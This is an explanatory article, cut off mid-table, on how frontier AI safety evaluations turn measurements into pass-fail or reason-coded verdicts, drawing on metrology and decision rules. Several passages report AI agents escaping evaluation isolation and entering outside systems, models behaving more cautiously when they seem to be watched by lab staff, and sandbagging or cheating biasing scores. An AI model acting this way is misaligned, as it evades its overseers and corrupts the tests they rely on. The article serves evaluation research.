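# Pass-fail verdicts and reason-coded results in frontier AI safety evaluations

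## What are pass-fail and reason-coded safety results?

A frontier AI safety evaluation tests whether one of the most capable AI models could cause severe harm or help people cause it. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside evaluators run some of their own. Either can publish the outcome as a pass-fail or reason-coded result. A pass-fail result reports only whether the model met a stated safety requirement. A reason-coded result adds entries from a fixed vocabulary that record what the testers measured, the rule that turned the measurement into a verdict, what failed, and what might make the result invalid. Because the vocabulary is fixed, software can at least check the record's form, and at best can recompute the verdict from it.

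### What the tests try to establish

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. A rule about which models must be tested needs a more precise definition, and two proposals from mid-2026 offer different ones. The developer Anthropic asked the US Congress to cover models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the company behind them earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development, as Quartz (2026) reported. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that a standards body choose a set of benchmarks (fixed collections of test tasks) and treat any model that reaches certain thresholds on them as "Frontier-class". Anthropic's definition would exclude a very capable model from a small company, while Hassabis's would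 include it, but only after someone had tested it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Anthropic's proposal lists four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. These evaluations are based on threat modelling, in which testers, usually with subject experts, identify threats and estimate their size. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes the common types of test. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer already judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new one is probably no riskier.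 This inference depends on the earlier judgement being correct. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific capability, such as the ability to complete a step at which an attack would otherwise stall.

High scores in these tests are a bad sign for safety, so the usual terms can be misleading. A model *solves* individual tasks, but it *passes* the evaluation if it meets the safety requirement, which may mean solving very few of them.

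Safeguard tests assess the protections around a model: refusal training, output filters, and account monitoring. A highly capable model can fail a capability requirement but pass a safeguard requirement. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make the system fail. It tends to produce a list of successful attacks rather than a score. An empty list may mean that the protections are strong or that the red team had too little time, and a bare "pass" does not show which.

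All of these tests show how a model behaved while it was being tested. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who appeared to be giving them. When that person appeared to work at an AI laboratory, models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but laboratory employees run many safety tests, so readers have some reason to want to know who gave the model its tasks.

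### The conformity-assessment chain

Older industries have an established process for checking that a product meets a safety rule and then marking it as compliant. Engineers call this conformity assessment. Bicycle helmets, for example, go through it.

The first link is a requirement. The European helmet standard EN 1078, for example, requires that the dummy head inside the helmet undergo no more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity when the helmet strikes an anvil at a set speed. The second link is the test, in which a laboratory drops the helmet and measures that acceleration. The third is a statement of conformity, which states whether the helmet conforms, based on a comparison of the measurement with the limit. A decision rule, fixed beforehand, governs how to account for measurement error when the result is close to the limit. A certificate is a formal attestation by a third party,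 neither maker nor buyer, that the product meets the requirement. In accreditation, a separate body examines the laboratory or the certifier and attests that it is competent and impartial.

A requirement must be agreed before a certificate can have a clear meaning, however good the tester. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint for governing frontier AI. It argued that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence, although they look like a list, and that the most important ones, including severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not state.

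Frontier models have the middle of the chain, part of its beginning and almost none of its end. Requirements are mostly developers' own commitments, with thresholds they set themselves. No shared standard sets a numerical limit for, say, skill at network intrusion. For AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own), formal guidance from ISO, the international standards organisation, is still at an early roadmapping stage, according to Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust*. It is also unsettled what the requirement should apply to. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, argues that approval should attach to a model together with its permitted actions and protective controls, since the same model poses a different risk when it can send an email than when it can only draft one. That seems right, and it would require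 many more verdicts.

Testing is the best-developed link. Developers test their own models, and government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce also test them. Developers also make a loose form of statement of conformity when they conclude in a model report, the document that describes a model's safety testing, that the model stays below their own threshold. In conformity assessment, this is a first-party declaration, the weakest kind.

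No certificate covers a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. Some AI companies are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how a company manages its AI work and sets no limit on what a model can do. There is no accreditation for auditors either, because, as Krywko found, no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves, so an accreditation body would have nothing to examine auditors against. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to write some themselves, through a new body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to the Chinese finance portal 金融界, in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the body would set qualifications for auditors of models and laboratories and turn the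 companies' voluntary commitments into standards of practice.

### Four ways to publish one result

Suppose a developer must ensure that its model, Heron, solves no more than 20 per cent of a certain kind of network-intrusion task with its safeguards off. To allow for measurement uncertainty, the testers count only a score of 15 per cent or less as a pass. They give Heron 200 tasks. It refuses to attempt 14 and solves 24, or 12 per cent of the 200, so it passes.

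| Form | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Heron, network-intrusion requirement: met. |
| Graded verdict | Heron, network intrusion: grade B, on a scale from A to D where A and B are passes. |
| Verdict with coded reasons | Met. Requirement NI-1, version 3. Solved: 24 of 200. Limit for a measured score: 15%. Limit for the true value: 20%. Elicitation: level 2 of 3. Failure modes: none. Validity: TASKS-REFUSED, 14. |
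| Full evidence | All of the above, with the 200 tasks, the harness, a transcript of every attempt, the scoring code and the testers' notes. |

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. The *harness* is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model works on a task. The codes and the model are both fictional.

The forms of result differ in how much they reveal about the 14 refusals. The testers counted a refused task as unsolved. Had they dropped those tasks, Heron would have solved 24 of 186, about 13 per cent, and still passed. But an attacker who found a way round the refusals would have a model that attempts every task. If Heron could then solve seven of the 14, it would fail, and if it could solve all of them, its score would be 19 per cent. A reader can quickly work this out from the coded record, but not from the bare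 verdict or the grade, since a pass or a B looks the same with or without refusals. Only the full evidence would let a reader examine the refusals and judge whether a better harness would have got Heron to try.

Software could do part of this checking. A program can use the coded record to confirm that 24 of 200 is under 15 per cent and that "met" therefore follows, but not that the testers counted the 24 correctly. The refusals would also be missing from the record if the vocabulary had no code for them or the testers had left the code out.

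### Who reads the results

How much detail is useful depends on who is reading.

| Reader | Bare verdict | Graded verdict | Coded reasons | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Avoid a model that failed | Prefer one product to another | Little, unless a journalist or review site translates | Almost nothing |
| Buyers | Write "must pass" into a contract | Demand a minimum grade | Check whether the test conditions resemble their own use | Commission a review of their own |
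| Insurers | Make cover conditional on a pass | Set price bands | Exclude or price particular failure modes | Build their own estimates of loss |
| Regulators | Allow or block a release | Scale duties to the grade | Recompute the verdict and spot a weak test | Investigate, and overturn the verdict |
| Researchers | Count passes and fails | Follow rough trends | Pool results across models | Repeat the test and find its errors |
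| Rival developers | Advertise against a model that failed | Aim for the next grade up | See which weaknesses others have met | Copy the methods, or train on the tasks |
| Attackers | Pick a model that failed | Pick the weakest model | Concentrate on a named weakness | Reuse attacks that worked |

Users gain almost nothing from detail beyond the grade, and too much detail can overwhelm even professionals. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as much done as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A fixed vocabulary partly solves this problem because it picks out the few facts on which the verdict depends.

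Investors may become another audience, and their needs are probably close to those of insurers. *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (Traders Magazine, 1 December 2026) describes the exchange's proposal for annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting.

The last two rows of the table pose a problem because a developer cannot publish a record for regulators and researchers and also keep it from rivals and attackers. The choice between the two forms therefore depends on a trade-off among comparability, gaming and information hazards. Comparability is how well two results support a conclusion about which model, or version of a model, is safer in the respect tested. Gaming is any way of getting a better published result without making the model safer. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading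 true information.

### The calls for certification in 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July 2026 the heads of three leading developers, Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, all wanted outside tests of frontier models before release. They also wanted bodies that would set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models too dangerous for general use. In an essay that month, Hassabis proposed that laboratories at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved robust, a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. His template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers under federal oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned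 later in July that early design choices would decide whether such a regulator worked.

The companies then acted without waiting for the federal government. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) described a plan modelled on FINRA, though the laboratories had first wanted federal oversight. 金融界 reported a target date of late 2026 or early 2027 and said the body would operate without government supervision.

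Some of the pressure came from safety tests that had gone wrong. *谷歌首席科学家警告* (刘, 2026) describes OpenAI's July disclosure that AI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolation from the internet and entered some systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed three comparable cases the same month.

At the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis called AI agent hacks "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for "real and effective safety standards" like those of other industries. Hassabis also called for an international standards body and for dynamic certification that is proportionate to the risks and adapts quickly as the technology changes, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares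 internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). A few days earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) had called for evidence, arguing that the public should not have to accept what AI systems produce on institutional faith alone.

Hassabis's essay does not specify how the standards body would publish its assessments. A test that a model must pass before deployment produces only a pass or fail by default, and he lists model cards with technical details separately, as a practice that laboratories would be encouraged to adopt. He also wants the body to update its evaluations regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and to replace tests that have become too easy, so passes from January and April could refer to different tests. Readers would need at least the version number, which is already a coded reason, to tell them apart.

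## How does a measurement become a pass or a fail?

Heron's testers required that the model solve no more than 20 per cent of the intrusion tasks, but they passed it only if it scored 15 per cent or less. They needed two limits because a score on 200 tasks is only an estimate of how often the model would succeed on tasks of that kind. Metrology, the science of measurement, has rules for deriving the second limit from the first, and laboratories apply them to drinks cans and waste water. The same arithmetic works for AI evaluations with little change, but its assumptions are harder to meet.

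### Tolerance limits and acceptance limits

The standard reference is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which metrologists know as JCGM 106. It defines a tolerance limit (TL) as a bound on the permissible values of the property itself. A regulation might allow waste water to contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. Nobody can observe the true concentration, only an instrument's reading, so the guide adds an acceptance limit (AL), a bound on the readings that count as a pass. The gap between the two limits is the guard band, w = TL − AL.

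The right width for the guard band depends on how far the reading might be from the true value. The standard uncertainty, u, is the standard deviation of the values that the property could reasonably have, given the measurement. Laboratories usually report the expanded uncertainty, U = 2u. If the property's possible values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, there is about a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies within U of the reading.

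The conformance probability is the probability that the item meets the requirement, given the reading y. For an upper limit and a normal distribution, it is

p = Φ((TL − y) / u)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. A reading exactly at the tolerance limit gives a conformance probability of 50 per cent. A reading 1.645u below the limit gives 95 per cent, and one 2u below it gives 97.7 per cent.

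Metrologists call the probability that a verdict accepts a bad item the consumer's risk and the probability that it rejects a good one the producer's risk, after the people each error usually harms. For a frontier model, the consumer is anyone the model could help to harm, including people who have never used it. Moving the acceptance limit lowers one risk and raises the other. In an example from the OIML guide, a machine makes 100 resistors, of which 90 conform. Inspection with a narrow guard band passes 83 of the good ones and one of the bad ones. This cuts the share of bad resistors reaching customers from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the factory scraps seven good ones. Only a better measurement or a better machine would reduce both risks.

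The resistor calculation depends on how the machine's output varies, which the factory learned by measuring a large sample. Developers release only a few frontier models a year, and each differs from the last, so there is no comparable sample. An evaluator can instead estimate the risk for the particular model being tested. Borderline results are also likely to be common, because scores move towards any fixed upper limit as models improve. Errors are most frequent near that limit.

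### Decision rules

*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes three schemes for turning a measurement into a verdict.

- **Simple acceptance.** The acceptance limit equals the tolerance limit, so w = 0. If the reading is exactly at the limit, a pass has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.
- **Binary with a guard band.** Anything above TL − w fails. With w = U, a pass has less than a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, and with w = 0.83U, less than 5 per cent.
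- **Four-way.** A reading below TL − w is a pass, and one between there and TL is a conditional pass. Between TL and TL + w it is a conditional fail, and above that it is a fail.

A guard band can also favour the producer, as in the OIML guide's example of speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent, police who want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. A regulator that had to prove a model dangerous before blocking it would be using the same kind of rule.

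Simple acceptance can also pass an item when the measurement is too uncertain to show that it conforms. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, gives the example of a reading of 0.5 against a tolerance of ±1. The item passes whether u is 0.1, which makes the conformance probability practically 100 per cent, or 10, which makes it 8 per cent. UKAS concludes that simple acceptance is valid only when combined with a cap on the uncertainty. Without a cap, an AI model that solves one task out of seven (about 14 per cent) would pass a 20 per cent limit as easily as a model that solves 140 out of 1,000, even though its score is much less certain.

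ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to report its decision rule with its verdict. As ILAC quotes the standard, the laboratory must clearly define the specification and the rule, and agree the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one. It must also document the rule, taking into account the risk of false acceptance and false rejection. Its statement of conformity must identify the results it applies to, the specifications the item meets or does not meet, and the rule. The bare verdict on Heron would fall short because it gives neither the results nor the rule. The coded version comes close, but it does not explain how the testers got from 20 to 15 per cent. These clauses cover the laboratory's report to its customer, however, and a manufacturer may still show the public only a mark.

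### Fourteen tasks in a hundred

Suppose that another model solves 14 of 100 dangerous tasks, and that the tolerance limit is again 20 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample of their kind, the standard uncertainty of the score is

u = √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The score is 6 points, or 1.73 standard uncertainties, below the limit, so the conformance probability is Φ(1.73), about 96 per cent. Whether the score passes depends on the decision rule.

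| Decision rule | Acceptance limit | Verdict | Highest nominal risk that a pass is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance, w = 0 | 20% | Pass | 50% |
| Binary, w = 1.645u | 14.3% | Pass | 5% |
| Binary, w = 2u | 13.1% | Fail | 2.3% |
| Four-way, w = 2u | 13.1% for a full pass | Conditional pass | 2.3% for a full pass, 50% for a conditional one |

All four verdicts come from the same model, tasks and score, so a developer that chose between the two guard bands after seeing the score could choose its verdict. ILAC therefore expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement.

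The table's results also depend on a statistical choice that the table does not show. The formula for u uses the observed score, and a low score gives a smaller u than a true rate of 20 per cent would (3.5 points against 4.0). If u is calculated at the 20 per cent limit instead, a guard band of 1.645u puts the acceptance limit at 13.4 per cent, and the model fails. It also fails under an exact calculation from the binomial distribution. A model with a true rate of exactly 20 per cent would solve 14 or fewer of 100 tasks about 8 per cent of the time, and if every true rate was equally likely beforehand, the conformance probability is 93 per cent instead of 96. A rule that requires 95 per cent confidence therefore has to specify the formula as well to settle this case.

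The normal approximation fails when a model solves nothing, which is a common result in dangerous-capability tests. The formula gives u = 0 and a conformance probability of 100 per cent, even after a single attempt. But a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would fail ten attempts in a row about 11 per cent of the time. Ruling out a 20 per cent rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level takes 14 consecutive failures, and ruling out a 1 per cent rate takes 299.

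With at least 134 tasks, the borderline score of 14 per cent would pass even with w = 2u. Legal metrology, which covers instruments such as shop scales, can be much stricter. In one OIML example, an instrument can pass by simple acceptance only if the permitted range is at least 12 times the standard uncertainty. The permitted range here is 0 to 20 per cent, since a success rate cannot be negative, so meeting that standard at a score of 14 per cent would take about 430 tasks. Writing 430 good tasks is expensive, and running them all with a generous budget is even more expensive.

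Before calculating u, testers also have to decide what the score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a statistical framework for this. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Suppose the model solves the same 14 tasks every time it takes the test. Its benchmark accuracy is then 14 per cent with no uncertainty, and it passes under every rule in the table. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 3.5 points, because the model might have solved more of a different 100 tasks.

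A safety requirement should normally concern generalized accuracy, since attackers will not restrict themselves to the test set. According to NIST, the simple formula is valid for this purpose but gives wider intervals than necessary. Running each task several times narrows them. A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model, also narrows them but requires more assumptions. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. For the AI model that solved 14 of 100, such a method could turn a fail into a pass with the same score, so the decision rule should also specify the method.

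### When the error is not random

So far, the only source of error has been chance, both in which tasks the testers drew and in how the model performed on them. The OIML guide assumes that nearly all the remaining error is of this kind. Its procedures apply to a single quantity with an "essentially unique true value", and they assume that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it recognises. A steel block, for example, has one length at a given temperature, and if the micrometer reads high by a known amount, the laboratory subtracts that amount. A model's success rate, however, depends on the effort the testers put into eliciting it.

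One measurable part of that effort is the token budget. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on each attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these caps for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The models could also submit repeated answers, and software summarised their earlier work when it grew too long to process. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points, but that figure comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely (±11.0 points). Extra tokens made almost no difference on some other tests. Nearly doubling the cap added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark that testers already run with large budgets.

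The cybersecurity results are closer to the requirements at issue here. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined results from 71 tasks in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a cap of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Roughly 8 per cent of the institute's narrower cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

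If a requirement said that a model must not be able to complete The Last Ones, and testers set a cap of 20 million tokens, every model would pass on this evidence. If they ran 1,000 attempts and saw no completions, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3 per cent. That bound would apply only to the 20-million-token cap, so it couldn't be used to judge the success rate at 100 million tokens. UK AISI reported that, with larger budgets, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

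The same error can be added to the 14-in-100 example. If the test understates the model's success rate by b percentage points, the conformance probability becomes

p = Φ((TL − y − b) / u).

This is 96 per cent if b is 0, 88 per cent if b is 2, 50 per cent if b is 6 and 28 per cent if b is 8. If b is 8, increasing the sample to 1,000 tasks makes a false pass almost certain. A model that solves 140 of them has a standard uncertainty of only 1.1 points, so it passes comfortably under any rule in the table, although its success rate with a sufficient budget is about 22 per cent. Cheating and deliberate underperformance by the model can also bias a score, and a sampling interval doesn't account for them either.

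A metrologist would normally estimate b, add it to the score and include the correction's uncertainty in u. AI testers could in principle do the same, but their corrections may be too uncertain to use. Suppose they used the FrontierMath gain and treated its ±11.0 points as a standard uncertainty. Combined with the 3.5 points from sampling, this gives u = √(3.5² + 11.0²), or about 11.5 points. A guard band of 2u would then be 23 points wide, and a model could fail a 20 per cent limit without solving a single task. These numbers are only illustrative, because mathematics is a poor guide to hacking, but they show why testers would have to measure the gain for each new model and kind of task. UK AISI found that newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a correction based on last year's models would probably be too small.

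Another response is to put the budget into the requirement, which would then limit the share of tasks that a model solves with, say, 50 million tokens, a stated harness and five attempts. That quantity has something close to a unique true value, and the metrology applies to it. The budget is then the difficult choice. It should reflect what a plausible attacker would spend, and the right number of tokens rises as tokens get cheaper, so a requirement that was sensible in January may be lax by December. The choice of budget can change the verdict. UK AISI measured the length of cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimated the length that the most capable models complete 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. With a limit of eight hours, the models would pass at the lower budget and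 fail at the higher one.

A third possibility is to make adequate elicitation a condition of passing. UK AISI treats a score that is still rising at the budget cap as a lower bound on capability. When a dangerous capability must stay below a limit, a lower bound can justify a fail but not a pass, because more effort would raise the score. A decision rule could require the curve to be nearly flat before it allows a pass, much as UKAS requires a cap on uncertainty before it allows simple acceptance. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if the gain from the last doubling of the budget, converted to a rate per tenfold increase, is below one percentage point. If that were the criterion, none of the ten models would qualify for a pass on the 71 cyber tasks. Even a flat curve is imperfect evidence, because a time limit or a poor harness can also flatten it.

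Unlike a helmet, a model can also change after it is tested, because developers keep training it. Mythos Preview was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, UK AISI's other simulated network, but only at a later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) than the one the institute first reported on. The later checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, with a standard uncertainty of about 14 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is unclear. UK AISI noted that later iterations of the same model can change the institute's estimates of frontier capability. A verdict therefore needs to name the checkpoint, since the product name may cover several.

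### Requirements with several parts

The OIML guide deals with one property at a time, though it notes that conformity generally depends on several. Anthropic's proposal to Congress named four areas of danger. If a model had a conformance probability of 96 per cent in each, and the errors were independent, it would have about an 85 per cent chance of meeting all four requirements. A developer could truthfully report four passes, each at better than 95 per cent confidence, while the model had about a 15 per cent chance of exceeding at least one limit. In practice the errors are probably correlated, since a token budget that is too small lowers many scores together. The joint probability would then be higher than 85 per cent if the individual figures were right, but a shared bias is a reason to doubt those figures.

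The verdict also depends on how the parts combine. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps, and attackers need the model's help with both. The model is safe in this respect if it falls below the limit on *either* step. With independent errors and the same 96 per cent for each, the chance that it exceeds both limits is about 0.2 per cent. Requiring a pass on both steps would be much more cautious than the threat requires. But if attackers can complete one of the steps without the model, a pass on that step gives no protection, so whoever writes the threat model has to establish whether they can.

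A requirement can also include the conditions of the test. UKAS describes a packaging test in which a laboratory packs a glass bottle, drops it and looks for damage. The packaging passes if the bottle is unbroken, the drop height and temperature were within set ranges, and the laboratory measured both precisely enough. The height and temperature measurements have a standard uncertainty, but the finding that the bottle is unbroken does not. Where a test relies on a person's judgement, such as grading how far a textile has faded, UKAS suggests checking the examiner's reliability against reference samples. In AI evaluations, a red team's finding that it could not break a safeguard resembles the unbroken bottle. Its value depends on conditions that testers can measure, such as hours spent and the team's success rate against safeguards with known flaws.

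In the bottle example, any result that is not a pass is a fail, so broken glass and a faulty thermometer produce the same verdict. UKAS also gives rules with an extra outcome, "retest" or "undetermined", for measurements that justify neither conclusion. The result of testing a frontier model with too small a budget belongs in that category. If testers could only choose pass or fail, they would have to call the model safe or dangerous without evidence, or withhold the verdict.

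### Who sets the limit

Metrology cannot determine the 20 per cent limit. The OIML guide calls the choice of tolerance and acceptance limits "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of error. But part of the choice can be calculated. If wrongly passing a model is k times as bad as wrongly failing one, a pass has the lower expected loss only when the conformance probability is greater than k / (k + 1). A guard band of 1.645u, which requires a conformance probability of 95 per cent, is therefore right if a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false fail, and 2u is right for a ratio of about 43. These ratios may suit ball bearings, but if a false pass could enable an attack on a power grid and a false fail delays a product by a month, the ratio could easily be 1,000. The guard band would then be 3.09u, and the acceptance limit in the 14-in-100 example would fall to about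 9 per cent.

The tolerance limit itself is harder to justify. It should come from a threat model that links success on test tasks to harm in the world, and for most capabilities that link is loose. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that standard conformity assessment treats the threshold as fixed, although deriving it from data or expert knowledge adds uncertainty. If experts put the right limit for the 14-in-100 model at 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability that the model's true rate was below the limit would fall from 96 to about 84 per cent. There is a good argument for a fixed limit in law, since drivers benefit from a fixed speed limit even though it is somewhat arbitrary, but a verdict based on such a limit is not a precise measure of danger.

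Official guidance on AI testing has so far concentrated on measurement. NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of practices for benchmark testing. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI measurement, published a best-practice document that does not cover the interpretation of results, red-teaming or the evaluation of agents. Developers mostly fill the gap by setting their own thresholds and deciding how close to them a score may come. This departs from normal laboratory practice under ILAC's guidelines, where the recipient of a pass-or-fail statement specifies the decision rule because the recipient bears the risk that the statement is wrong. For a frontier model, the public bears much of that risk but has had no say in the rule.

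## What do developers and outside evaluators publish today?

Developers state in their model reports whether a new model has crossed their own thresholds. These threshold determinations matter because the company has usually promised stronger safeguards for a model that crosses one. Outside evaluators publish results in other formats, including the dollar price of breaking a model's safeguards and the failure rate for each hazard. The reasons mostly appear in prose and charts, and the wording changes each time, so readers often have to reconstruct the rule that turned a score into a verdict.

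### Threshold determinations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers one model with two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block certain biology and hacking tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic tested Mythos against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent", a judgement it held "with some uncertainty".

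Each threshold has a yes-or-no answer, and the two together make a three-step scale. Anthropic's summary mentions "some uncertainty" without quantifying it, so readers can't tell whether a model passes with a 60 per cent chance of being below the limit or needs 95 per cent. A testing laboratory's decision rule would specify the required probability.

Anthropic grades alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures that models had misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A reader who saw only the grades might conclude that the new model had scored worse than the old one, which Anthropic did not say.

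OpenAI and Google DeepMind have worded their determinations differently. The examples below date from spring 2025. Both companies have released several models since, so the examples show how a verdict can be phrased, not how dangerous current models are. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects them, along with one on an older Anthropic model.

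| Model | Determination on biological or chemical weapons | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI placed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make biological weapons of a known kind | Binary (below the "high" threshold), with a warning that the model is close |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" | Binary, with a reason in words |
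| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | The model might have dangerous capabilities, so it needs stronger safeguards | "Cannot rule out" |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 | Binary at each threshold, with unquantified uncertainty |

The wording of a rule can decide the verdict. Suppose a model gets its user past a bottleneck in half of all attempts. It would pass under Google DeepMind's wording because it does not do so "consistently", but it would fail if the company had to rule out meaningful help. In metrological terms, a "cannot rule out" rule has a guard band, a safety margin that protects the public, while the word "consistently" makes the limit more lenient.

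### Do the results support the verdicts?

Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, had one main complaint about what they published in 2025, which was that they mostly did not explain how they could report strong capability scores and still conclude that the model was safe. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It said the first was "reaching saturation", meaning that scores were becoming too high for the test to be informative. On the other three, the model matched or beat human experts. Google DeepMind gave results on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the verdict depended on.

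The cybersecurity sections had the same gap. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, yet one of them, Deep Research, solved 70 per cent. OpenAI had not published a limit, so a reader could not tell whether 70 per cent was well below a failing score or close to one. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, although the company had not published its limits either.

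Stein-Perlman also doubted the scores themselves. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman picked these cases by hand because the companies had published too little for a systematic analysis, so they show that poor elicitation happens but not how often.

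One reader replied that very high thresholds may be reasonable because tests mostly consist of short, self-contained tasks, while real work requires long memory and learning on the job. A model can therefore beat experts on a test and still be of little practical help. That may well be right, but the companies could have made this argument in their reports, where others could have tested it.

### STREAM

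*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to address such gaps. It sets out what a model report should contain for each chemical or biological benchmark, and includes example answers and a three-page template. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and used reporting standards in other fields as precedents, including the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials. The requirements fall into six groups.

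| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test bears on, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the testers wrote the grading criteria, who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to draw out performance |
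| Performance | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How well humans did and who they were, or why a human comparison makes no sense and what replaces it |
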